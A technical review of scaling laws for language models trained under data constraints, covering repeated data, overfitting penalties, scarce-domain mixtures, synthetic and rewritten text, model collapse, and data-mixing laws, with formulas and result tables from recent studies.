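Muennighoff and colleagues studied the repetition of a whole corpus in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). In the standard law, they replaced the number of training tokens D with a smaller number, the effective data. If a corpus has U distinct tokens and the model makes R further passes after the first,

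D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

The fitted constant R* determines how quickly repeated text loses value. While the number of repeats, R, is much smaller than R*, a repeated token is worth almost as much as a fresh one. After many passes, the effective data approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*), where U is the number of unique tokens.

The original fit put R* at about 15. Four epochs then count as 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs as 10.6, and 40 epochs as 15.2, which is close to the ceiling. The common rule that up to four epochs are nearly as good as fresh data comes from this fit. Muennighoff and colleagues applied a similar formula to parameters, so that a model too large for its corpus gains little from its extra size. They advised developers with limited data to train smaller models for more epochs.

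They also found that up to half of the training tokens could be Python code without lowering average scores on natural-language tests, so a developer who is short of prose can roughly double the training data by adding code. Adding prose to code may not work as well, since in Luo and colleagues' experiments extra prose raised the loss on code for all but the smallest models. Neither result shows how many times a developer can repeat code.

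### An overfitting penalty

Under the effective-data formula, another epoch can never raise the loss. Real models do get worse when they memorise their training text at the expense of general patterns, which is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, with 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens and up to 16 epochs. They fitted the standard law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the other runs as if every token were fresh. The gap between this prediction and the actual loss is the cost of repetition, which they added to the law as a separate term:

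L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R^1.68 × N^1.35 / U^0.85

The data term counts repeated tokens in full, and the last term is the penalty for overfitting. The constant P and the three numerical exponents are fitted. The penalty grows faster than linearly with repetition, so doubling the number of extra passes multiplies it by 3.2. Doubling the model size multiplies it by 2.5, while doubling the amount of distinct text cuts it by almost half.

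This law explained 99% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A simpler penalty, P × R × N/U, has only one constant to fit and still explained 95%.

The table applies the fitted laws to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million distinct tokens. The effective-data column uses R* = 7.75, the value that fits these runs best.

| Epochs | Loss if all tokens were fresh | Loss, effective data | Loss, overfitting penalty |
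|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 3.07 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| 16 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

In every column, the floor and the model term together contribute 2.49. At 16 epochs, the effective-data formula counts the repeated text as 7.6 epochs of fresh data, which gives a data term of 0.59. The penalty law has a smaller data term, 0.43, but adds a penalty of 0.48. Its predicted loss is lowest at about eight epochs and rises after that. At four epochs the two formulas differ by less than 0.02, so the old four-epoch rule still holds in this example.

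Whether a larger model is better depends on the number of epochs. A model with 500 million parameters has a model term 0.12 lower than the smaller model's. At four epochs its penalty is 0.05 higher, so the larger model is still better. At eight epochs its penalty is 0.21 higher, so the smaller model is better.

For a fixed compute budget, the optimal model under the penalty law therefore tends to be larger and trained for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that was optimal under each law, given 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations.

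| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard law, repeats treated as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Effective data and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

This result is good evidence for the penalty law, because the winning model was about twice as large as any used in the fit. It also contradicts the advice from 2023. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the 2023 formula, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch losses. The 2023 formula also favours larger models when it is refitted to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs.

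The penalty's exact exponents are less certain. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same law to the 2023 runs, the penalty grew almost in proportion to the number of extra passes (an exponent of 1.04) and less than proportionally with model size (0.80). Repetition raised the loss in both sets of runs, but the faster-than-linear growth is clear only in the newer set.

The training method also matters a lot. Weight decay keeps a network's weights small, which discourages memorisation. Raising it tenfold cut the constant in the simpler penalty by about 70%. The stronger weight decay gave a higher loss in single-epoch training, but a lower one once the compute budget was large relative to the data. It also raised the fitted β from 0.43 to 0.53, a bigger change than most of the reported differences between domains.

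### Repeating a small part of the corpus

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on data in which 90% of the tokens were unrepeated and the other 10% were copies of a small subset. When that subset was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did no better than one half its size. They linked this drop in performance to induction heads, the parts of a network that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

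Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with models of 34 to 344 million parameters trained on deduplicated FineWeb-Edu. Copies again made up 10% of the training tokens. That share could be 1% of the corpus shown ten times or 0.01% shown a thousand times. Total training stayed the same, so only the concentration of the copies changed.

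The loss was highest at an intermediate number of copies. The worst case was a set of about 50,000 tokens shown 1,400 times for the smallest model, and about 4.5 million tokens shown 155 times for the largest. Across all model sizes and training lengths, the worst setting raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2%. Because loss falls slowly with compute, a small increase in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in compute. The largest model's worst run reached the same loss as a run without repetition would with 67% of the compute.

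A likely explanation is that a model can memorise a tiny set using little of its capacity, and it still learns general patterns from a large set shown a few times. A medium-sized set is small enough to memorise but large enough to take up a lot of capacity. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in linear regression, where the learner could see only some of the variables that determined the answer, so a peak can arise without anything specific to language models. The unseen variables act like noise. This noise partly cancels across r independent examples, so its variance grows in proportion to r, but it is identical in r copies of one example, so its variance grows as r².

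The most harmful number of copies fell roughly in inverse proportion to model size. If the trend continued, this number would be about six for a model with 10 billion parameters and would reach one, meaning no repetition, at about 60 billion, so the formula must break down before then. The paper's abstract says that the most harmful amount of repeated data grows faster than compute, but in the paper's fit it grows as C^0.93, which is slightly slower. It does grow much faster than the corpus size D, which grew only as about C^0.5 in these runs.

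The evidence that a peak exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact position or its equivalent in compute. Each setting had only one run, many of the peaks were broad, and the conversion to compute relies on a law fitted to six models.

### Repeating a scarce domain within a mixture

Most methods for choosing a data mixture assume that every domain has unlimited fresh text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They trained more than 2,000 models, with 101 to 805 million parameters, on a scarce domain mixed with plentiful generic text. The scarce domains included German, French, Swahili, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers.

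If the scarce domain makes up a share h of D training tokens and has U distinct tokens, the model trains on each of them r = hD/U times. With 50 million tokens of German, a 10% share of a 10-billion-token run means 20 passes. Sedova and colleagues varied h to find the value that gave the lowest loss on the scarce domain. The best number of passes rose with training length and reached 15 to 20, far above the four-epoch rule. Larger models started to overfit after fewer passes but still reached a lower minimum loss.

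These results are compatible with the damage that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured, because the two studies make different comparisons. Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated web text when fresh text of the same kind was available, and they measured the loss on that kind of text. Sedova and colleagues had no more German text, so their alternative to repeating it was to train on more English. A developer can find that 20 passes over a mathematics collection are best for mathematics but slightly raise the loss on everything else.

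The scaling law from this study combines the two sources of text:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

L = E + A/N^α + B × N^s / D_eff^β + w × h

Here R = r − 1, and τ is the value of a scarce-domain token relative to a generic one. Generic text never repeats, so its contribution keeps growing after further repeats of the scarce text stop helping. The factor N^s makes a shortage of data more harmful for larger models, and w × h is an extra penalty for giving the scarce domain a large share. Sedova and colleagues fitted a version for a single model size to the first half of each training run and used it to choose h in the second half. The median choice wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share, so the law is useful for a first estimate of h but not for setting it precisely.

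When the boundary of a domain is flexible, adding lower-quality text can be better than repeating the highest-quality text. Sedova and colleagues ranked web documents by quality and repeated only the top 1%, about 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss with this set was 2.80, against 2.33 for a much larger set from the next 9%. When they cut sets of different quality to the same size, the highest-quality set was the best. A developer short of mathematical text might therefore gain from including lower-quality mathematical pages.

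Liu and colleagues built a law for web text in which each quality level repeats a different number of times. It estimates how much information a model gains from each level i, then adds the levels together:

information = Σ f_i × U_i × log D × (1 − e^(−λ r_i / log D))

U_i is the number of distinct tokens, r_i is how many times the model sees each one, and f_i is larger for better text. The rate λ depends on model size and sets how quickly the benefit of repetition runs out. The loss is 3.74 × information^(−0.044). Liu and colleagues calculated this loss from scores on five tests, so the exponent 0.044 can't be compared with β.

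The law was fitted to 27 runs with up to 1.2 billion parameters. It then predicted the results of new mixtures and larger runs, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15%. This is the largest test of a repetition law among the 2026 studies, but it covers only different quality levels of English web text.

### Repetition after pretraining

Developers often fine-tune pretrained models on long worked solutions. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared repeating examples with adding fresh ones at this stage. Each run in their main comparison made 51,200 updates with one example per update, so a smaller dataset meant more epochs. They tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

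The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model reached an average accuracy of 17% after one pass over 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes over only 1,600 examples. Two Qwen3 models also did better with repetition, though their accuracy fell again after too many epochs. The gains stopped roughly when a model could predict nearly every token of its training examples. The comparison probably doesn't exaggerate the benefit of repetition, because the learning rate was the one that worked best for a single epoch.

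The loss on held-out solutions rose while accuracy improved, so the models were overfitting by the usual measure. Accuracy improved partly because repetition taught the models to finish their answers. Olmo 3 completed only 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may mostly bring out abilities that the model already has. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which fits this explanation.

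New examples still helped when the number of epochs stayed the same. Training for 16 epochs on mathematics solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter model gave 26% accuracy with 400 examples and 36% with 1,600. The gain from repeating data therefore shows only that one pass is too few.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers, also tolerates repetition. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and kept the total number of updates fixed. Using each problem up to 25 times made almost no difference to the error rate on new problems, but using each one 100 times caused clear overfitting. One probable reason is that the model writes new solutions each time it returns to a problem, so only the question repeats.

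Neither result justifies repeating a pretraining corpus 25 times, because both experiments started from models already trained on a huge amount of text and measured correct answers instead of prediction error.

### Differences between domains

Few of these experiments compare domains under the same conditions. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their whole study on FineWeb-Edu and found that the constant in the simpler penalty was only 5% lower than on FineWeb, a difference within the margin of error. This suggests that filtering web text hardly changes how often a developer can repeat it. By comparison, their strongest weight decay reduced the same constant 29-fold.

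Sedova and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. Their German, French and Swahili runs used the same training settings and showed the same pattern. The mathematics runs also showed this pattern, although larger models began to overfit more sharply. But these runs used a different tokenizer, batch size and learning rate, so the exact numbers of passes can't be compared with those for the languages. The two studies of training after pretraining don't include a comparison with ordinary web text.

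None of these studies fitted a repetition law to code alone. Code might tolerate less repetition because a model learns its common patterns quickly, or more because a larger share of it is worth memorising, such as the names and arguments of library functions. A researcher could help settle this with a small experiment that trains the same model on equal amounts of code and web text for 1, 4, 8 and 16 epochs and compares how far each loss rises above its single-pass forecast.

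### Exponents and coefficients under repetition

In the effective-data formula, training for a fixed number of epochs multiplies U by a constant, so the data term still shrinks as U^(−β) and only its coefficient changes. With R* = 7.75, for example, four epochs multiply U by 3.5, which lowers the data term to 59% of its single-epoch value at every corpus size. But if the corpus stays the same size and the number of epochs grows, the curve flattens. A researcher who fitted the standard law to total tokens could mistake this flattening for a smaller β or a higher floor.

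The penalty law also leaves α and β unchanged, but its extra term doesn't have to shrink with scale. If N and U grow in proportion and the number of epochs stays fixed, the fitted penalty grows as about N^0.49. For four epochs and 20 distinct tokens per parameter, it would be 0.004 at 1 billion parameters and 0.04 at 100 billion. With the stronger weight decay, the penalty would stay almost constant as N grows. The largest models in the fit had about 1 billion parameters, so the growth beyond that is uncertain.

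Lovelace and colleagues took α and β from single-epoch runs and didn't refit them, so their fixed exponents are partly an assumption. Sedova and colleagues tested an alternative in which each repeat weakens the data exponent. They fitted both laws to the first half of training and compared how much of the variation in the second half each law explained, giving more weight to runs with heavy repetition.

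| Scarce domain | Repetition reduces effective data | Repetition weakens the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| German | 95% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 88% | 55% |
| Wikipedia and scientific papers | 80% | 79% |

The effective-data law did better overall, though the alternative was slightly better at forecasting a larger model on Swahili (71% compared with 69%). The two laws also differ in more than how they treat repetition, since only the effective-data law adds a separate penalty for giving the scarce domain a large share. The evidence therefore moderately favours keeping the exponent from fresh data and modelling repetition separately. For code or mathematics, a developer would still need to measure the repetition constants on that domain, using the weight decay planned for the final run.

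## Synthetic text and the shape of the curve

A developer who runs short of text can also have a model write more. The model may rewrite existing web pages in a new style, keeping most of their content, or write new textbooks or exercises, using existing pages only as a source of topics. Developers can also recycle text by training each new model on the output of the one before it. Rewriting has mostly helped in recent experiments, while recycling can stop a model from improving at all, so results from one are weak evidence about the other.

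### Rewritten pages and new textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote pages from Common Crawl as clear, Wikipedia-style prose or as lists of questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters from outlines based on such pages. Each training set was pure Common Crawl, pure synthetic text of one type, or a mixture that was one-third or two-thirds synthetic. They tested every model on natural English text without code or mathematics.

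They fitted L = E + B/D^β to runs of up to 100 billion tokens on models with 1 billion parameters, and forecast the loss at 200 billion tokens with an average error of 0.41%. They also fitted L = E + A/N^α to models of up to 2 billion parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens, and forecast the loss at 3 billion parameters with an error of 0.30%. They then trained about 400 more models to find the best share of each type of synthetic text.

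| Synthetic text | As data grow | As models grow | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality prose | Alone, no better than web text; mixtures clearly better | Alone, falls behind web text | About 30% throughout |
| Questions and answers | Same pattern | Same pattern | Falls from about 50% to 30% |
| Textbooks | Alone, clearly worse; a one-third mixture overtakes web text after about 20 billion tokens | The mixture's advantage shrinks | Under 5% at small scales, then rises |

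At the larger data budgets, a mixture with one-third rewritten text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much data as Common Crawl to reach the same loss. A smaller coefficient B would save the same proportion of data at every budget. A lower loss floor saves a growing proportion as the budget increases, because the mixture eventually reaches a loss that natural text can't reach with any amount of data.

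Kang and colleagues also fitted the full scaling law in N and D, and the mixture with one-third high-quality prose had the lowest loss floor. Pure textbook text had a lower projected floor than Common Crawl even though its measured loss was clearly higher, so the floors are not all credible. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rewriting may have come from cleaning the text.

Larger models didn't always generate better training text. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was better for training than text from a 3-billion-parameter model, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion model's, and its high-quality prose was worse.

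### A floor that depends on the mixture

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested a law in which rewriting changes only the floor:

L = E(h) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here h is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and α and β are the same for every h. When natural text repeats, the law adds an overfitting penalty adapted from Lovelace and colleagues. They trained models on FineWeb-Edu with eleven values of h, using rewrites by SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters). After they subtracted the natural-only loss at each compute budget, the best losses from nine budgets fell close to a single curve in h. The losses typically deviated from this curve by 0.004 bits per byte, while the best h lowered the loss by about 0.08 bits per byte.

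The law, fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 operations, also predicted the losses of four models trained with 10^22 operations to within 1.4%. This is good evidence that the main effect is on the floor, though it doesn't rule out a modest change in the exponents. In separate fits for each share, the best D scaled as anything from C^0.45 to C^0.57.

The best share also depends on how much compute rewriting takes. Rewriting a token takes about 4 operations per parameter of the rewriter, and training on it takes another 6 per parameter of the new model. With SmolLM2 as the rewriter, a rewritten token takes about three times as much compute as a natural one for a model with 550 million parameters, but only 5% more for one with 22 billion. The best share therefore rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22. The table gives the results for the four large models, each with 22 billion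 parameters and 76 billion training tokens. Losses are in bits per byte.

| Share of rewrites | Loss, general text | Loss, mathematics | Loss, code | Accuracy, knowledge and commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |

The general score is an average over 16 sources, and the only code source accounts for 32% of the improvement. On C4, an ordinary web corpus, rewriting made practically no difference (0.828 compared with 0.827). SmolLM2 had trained on far more code and mathematics than FineWeb-Edu contains, and its rewrites probably passed some of that on.

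The best share of synthetic text also depends on the natural corpus. On DCLM, a stronger web corpus, it was only about 8%, even without counting the compute used for rewriting, and the gain was 0.006 bits per byte. The share of about 30% found in both studies therefore does not apply to every corpus.

Rewriting also helped when the rewriter had little outside knowledge. Roberts and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter rewriter on 5 billion natural tokens and 7 million tokens of example rewrites from a stronger model. They then trained a new model of the same size with enough compute for 24 passes over the natural text. Repeating only natural text gave a final loss of 1.51 bits per byte, after a low of 1.24 during training. With 71% rewrites, the final loss was about 1.16. Some of the benefit therefore comes from varied text instead of exact repeats.

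### Generated mathematics questions

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated new mathematics questions instead of rewriting pages. They extracted concepts from about 520,000 mathematical web pages, then used one large model to combine the concepts into questions and another to write the answers. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to 7.4 million of these examples (4.5 billion tokens) and measured the error rate on MATH, a set of competition problems.

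Because the models already knew some mathematics, the usual power law fitted poorly, and they used a rectified law:

error = E + B/(D_pre + D^β)

D_pre represents what the model learned before fine-tuning. It keeps the error finite at D = 0 and makes the curve start out flat. The law forecast the results of the largest runs well. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 60.0% accuracy, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.3%.

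Qin and colleagues conclude that returns flatten at around 300 billion tokens, where they forecast accuracies of 80.9% and 81.6%, but that is 67 times the largest dataset they used. The same curves also predict that the 3-billion-parameter model overtakes the 8-billion one at a trillion tokens, which suggests that the fitted floors are unreliable. So the experiment shows predictable gains up to 4.5 billion tokens but doesn't establish where they end.

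The way the questions are made also affects how soon the gains end. In a test with only 2,000 source pages, adding rephrased versions of existing questions soon stopped helping, while adding questions that combined concepts in new ways kept improving the model up to 300,000 examples.

### Losing rare text

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) explain how synthetic text could break a scaling law in *A Tale of Tails*. They start from Hutter's memorising learner. The learner's error on natural data falls as D^−β, where β = s/(1+s), when the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+s).

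Now suppose that a model generates the training data and never produces any item beyond rank m. The learner can't learn the missing items however much synthetic data it gets. In natural data, their combined frequency is

Σ k^−(1+s) over all k > m, which is proportional to m^−s

The error on natural data is therefore, up to constants,

error ≈ D^(−s/(1+s)) + m^(−s)

Only the first term shrinks with more data, so the curve flattens beyond D = m^(1+s), where the two terms are about equal.

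If s = 0.5 and m = 1,000, then β is one third, the missing items make up 2.4% of natural data, and the plateau begins at around 30,000 examples. At that point the error is about 3.0% with natural data and 3.2% with synthetic data. After a million examples it is 0.9% with natural data but 2.4% with synthetic data. A researcher who fitted a scaling law to the small runs would see almost no sign of the plateau.

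Rare items can disappear for two reasons. Developers often have models sample only from the more likely next tokens. And a generator trained on D₀ examples has rarely seen items with a frequency below 1/D₀, which puts the cut-off at about m = D₀^(1/(1+s)). The second term then becomes D₀^−β, so unlimited synthetic data is worth roughly as much as the generator's own training set. If this happens over n generations,

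error ≈ D^−β + n × D₀^−β

When D₀ is fixed, the floor rises with each generation. If every generation uses D examples, then D₀ = D and the error is (n + 1) × D^−β, so only the coefficient grows.

Synthetic data may instead contain rare items but produce them less often than natural data does. If their frequencies fall as k^−(1+s′), with s′ larger than s, the error on natural data falls as D^(−s/(1+s′)), so the scaling exponent is smaller. The paper gives the condition as a smaller s′, but that would speed up learning. Sampling at a temperature τ below 1 favours likely outputs. It divides 1 + s by τ, which multiplies the scaling exponent by τ. At a temperature of 0.9, an exponent of 0.33 becomes 0.30, and halving the error takes 10 times as much data instead of 8.

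Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Wikipedia passages and then on completions written by earlier fine-tuned models. The curves flattened, and the second generation of synthetic text was much less useful than the first. Mixing in 2% of original text greatly reduced the damage. In the theory, if 2% of the data is natural, the plateau ends once D is 50 times its value at the start of the plateau. The original exponent then returns, with a coefficient 3.7 times larger if β is one third. This full recovery requires questions with a single right answer. In ordinary text, a mixture also teaches the model some wrong probabilities, which keep the error above a floor.

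Kang and colleagues consider their poor results with textbooks largely consistent with this kind of collapse. But lost items should do the most harm at large data budgets, and the textbooks did the most harm at small ones. A larger coefficient fits that pattern better than a plateau does.

### Replacing natural text or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that collapse comes from throwing away the original data. They trained a series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories. When each model's output replaced the previous dataset, the loss rose with every generation. When they kept all the earlier data and added the new output, the loss stayed level or fell. In a control where the dataset grew but contained only these models' output, the loss still rose, though more slowly, so dataset size alone doesn't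 explain the result. TinyStories is itself synthetic, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether rare human text is lost.

They also proved that in linear regression, if new data replace old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total error after n generations is proportional to n. If data accumulate, the i-th dataset makes up only 1/i of the training data, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded. If the dataset grows but is purely synthetic, the contributions shrink only as 1/i, and the error grows as log n.

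Even if the error from synthetic data stays bounded, it can set a floor that more data doesn't lower. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, define collapse as the point where more data stops helping, and found that even 1% synthetic data can cause it in a regression model. This doesn't contradict the accumulation result, which concerns many generations of training. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) also studies this floor and finds that synthetic data can help by reducing bias.

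Other work finds that collapse depends on the source of the data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can train on synthetic data alone without collapsing if the generator relies on stable sources. Rewriting web pages is similar, because every rewritten document starts from a natural one.

Synthetic text may still help large models less. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that more capable models respond to texts with the same meaning almost as if they were exact copies, and that adding more synthetic text brings little new variety of meaning. Its experiments used small models. Roberts and colleagues report that *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) projected that paraphrases would stop helping above 7 billion parameters. Their own 22-billion-parameter model did benefit, but it had plenty of fresh natural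 text, while the projection was for paraphrases of a fixed corpus.

Some developers already train on mostly or entirely synthetic text. In *It's All Training* (2026), the company PleIAs describes models trained only on SYNTH, nearly 80 billion tokens that other models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The largest has 13 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. A 600-million-parameter model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than the same network trained on Wikipedia or educational documents and then fine-tuned to answer questions. The paper also cites a run in which Lin and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 further on a trillion tokens of synthetic study material and beat much larger models on factual questions. These runs show that heavy use of synthetic text does not always ruin a model. But they cover only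 one generation of training on model-written text, and their test scores may not show whether the models lost rare knowledge.

### Why a lower loss can mislead

The floor in the rewriting law has two parts:

E(h) = entropy of the test text + mismatch between the test text and the training mixture

The mismatch is the extra loss from predicting with the mixture's probabilities instead of the test text's own. If the test text is natural text from the same source, the mismatch is zero at h = 0 and rises as rewrites are added. If the test text consists of rewrites, the mismatch falls to zero at h = 1. Which training text looks best can therefore depend on the test text.

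Synthetic text is also easier to predict, because generators favour likely words. The PleIAs model with 600 million parameters reached a loss of 1.19 nats per token on SYNTH, while Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable loss on web text at 2.15. The tokenizers differ, but the gap mostly reflects how predictable the text is. PleIAs projected a lower minimum for SYNTH than for its two natural corpora, but warned that losses on different corpora aren't directly comparable and compared the models on other tests instead.

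Natural test text avoids this problem, but others remain. In the table of 22-billion-parameter models, adding 32% rewrites lowered the general loss by 7% but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Some rewrites contained arithmetic mistakes and invented details, and Roberts and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened. A fair comparison needs natural test text, preferably written before language models were common, with separate results for each domain.

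### Effects on the exponent, coefficient and floor

| Change to the training text | Main effect on natural-text loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adding rewritten web pages | Floor falls, then rises if the share is too high | Controlled runs up to 10^22 operations |
| Adding new textbooks | Coefficient probably rises | Losses at different data budgets |
| Cutting off rare items | Floor rises, which creates a plateau | Theory and fine-tuning experiments |
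| Recycling equally large datasets | Coefficient rises with each generation | Theory |
| Making rare items less frequent | Exponent falls | Theory |

The evidence is strongest that rewriting affects the floor of the loss curve. Ardalani and colleagues found different exponents for rewritten web text in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a separate study from Kang and colleagues'. But they fitted each corpus separately, so some of the difference could come from the floor. The flattening in the Llama 2 experiment could likewise reflect a change in the exponent, the floor or both.

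A developer who plans to train partly on rewritten text can reasonably start with the exponents from natural text and measure the loss floor at the planned mix. If one model's output will train the next, small runs are a poor guide because the curve may flatten only at larger scales. In that case, the developer should keep the natural text in the corpus and test separately on rare material.

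## Predicting the loss of an untried data mixture

A developer can combine web text, code, mathematics and synthetic text in any proportions, but can afford to train a large model on only one or two mixtures. A data-mixing law is a formula that predicts the loss on each domain from every domain's share of the training tokens. Researchers fit it to small models trained on some mixtures and use it to predict the loss for others. Recent laws are usually accurate to within 1% or 2%, which is not precise enough to choose the best mixture, because the losses of good mixtures often differ by less.

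### An exponential law

The best-known early law comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, which first appeared in 2024. For a fixed model size and number of tokens, they proposed

L_i = E_i + K_i × exp(Σ t_ij h_j)

L_i is the loss on domain i, and h_j is the share of training tokens from domain j. E_i is the part of that loss that no change of mixture can remove. The coefficient t_ij is negative if text from domain j helps the model predict domain i. If it is −3 for the effect of code on code, and other text has no effect, raising the share of code by ten percentage points multiplies the removable part of the loss by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, whatever the share was before. Ye and colleagues rejected a power law in h because it gives an infinite loss at a share of zero, whereas real models can predict text from a domain they were not trained on, though less well.

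A law fitted to 24 mixtures of GitHub code, books and web pages predicted the losses for eight other mixtures with an average error of 0.037 on code and about 0.008 on books and web pages.

To reach larger scales, "Data Mixing Laws" extrapolates the loss for each mixture to more training steps and then to a larger model, and fits the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. The paper used models of 70 to 410 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, to choose a mixture for training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. With this mixture, the larger model needed 73% of the steps to match the final loss of the default mixture.

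### Mixture and scale in one formula

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the mixture, N and D into a single formula, which they fitted separately for each test domain. Their additive law is

L = E + 1/Σ(c_i × h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constants c_i and γ_i describe how much training domain i helps on the test domain. The second term doesn't shrink with scale, so the mixture moves only the floor, as in the law for rewritten web pages. In their joint law, the floor depends on the mixture in the same way, but A and B do too:

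A_h = (Σ a_i h_i)^p and B_h = (Σ b_i h_i)^q

Both laws use the same exponents α and β for every mixture, though the exponents can differ between test domains. Shukor and colleagues also tried a "full" law in which the exponents change with the mixture. On models larger than those used for fitting, the full law had an average error of 1.21% for seven domains of SlimPajama, compared with 1.30% for the joint law. For four domains of The Pile, the full law's error was 1.00% and the joint law's was 0.90%. Fixed exponents are therefore good enough for forecasts over this range.

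Scaling exponents may not be exactly constant across mixtures. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) proves that, in a form of linear regression, combining two sources can give a larger exponent than either source alone. In its simulations with transformers, the loss on the target domain also fell faster with a mixture. Hamidieh and colleagues' fits to open models also allow the data exponent to vary with the mixture. Shukor and colleagues' experiments can't rule out such variation, because a change in an exponent can be offset by a change in a coefficient when a scaling law is fitted.

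### Whether the best mixture depends on scale

Under the additive law, the terms in N and D are the same for both mixtures, so their losses differ only in their floors. The mixture that is better at a small scale is therefore better at every scale, and a developer can find it with small models. This also holds for the average loss over several domains.

Under the joint law, the terms don't cancel. Suppose one mixture adds 0.30 to the floor and has B = 4,000, while another adds 0.27 and has B = 5,000. With β = 0.4 and the model term ignored, the first mixture's loss is lower by 0.07 at 10 billion tokens. At a trillion tokens, the second mixture's loss is lower by 0.014, because the data terms have shrunk and the floor matters more. The two losses are equal at about 200 billion tokens.

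Shukor and colleagues saw such a shift when they fitted the joint law to models of images and text. The law predicted that larger models should train on more plain text. But models trained on the mixtures from the two laws performed about equally well, so the shift had little practical effect for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Errors on larger models

In the main language experiment, Shukor and colleagues fitted the laws to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 46 billion tokens with up to 60 mixtures per model size. They then predicted the losses of 3-billion-parameter models trained on 20 to 100 billion tokens with four new mixtures.

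| Test domain | Error, additive law | Error, joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| arXiv | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |

The joint law fits the small models better on every domain, as expected, since it has more constants, but it predicts the larger models better on only two domains. Loss is easiest to predict on web text. The joint law's error on code is about seven times its error on C4, so an average over all domains can hide a poor forecast for the domain a developer cares about.

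The fitting runs took about 2.5 × 10^22 operations, four times as many as training one of the later 7-billion-parameter models. The method therefore saves compute only if the final model is much larger or if fewer runs are enough. In a separate test, about 10 mixtures were enough for four domains and about 20 for six or eight.

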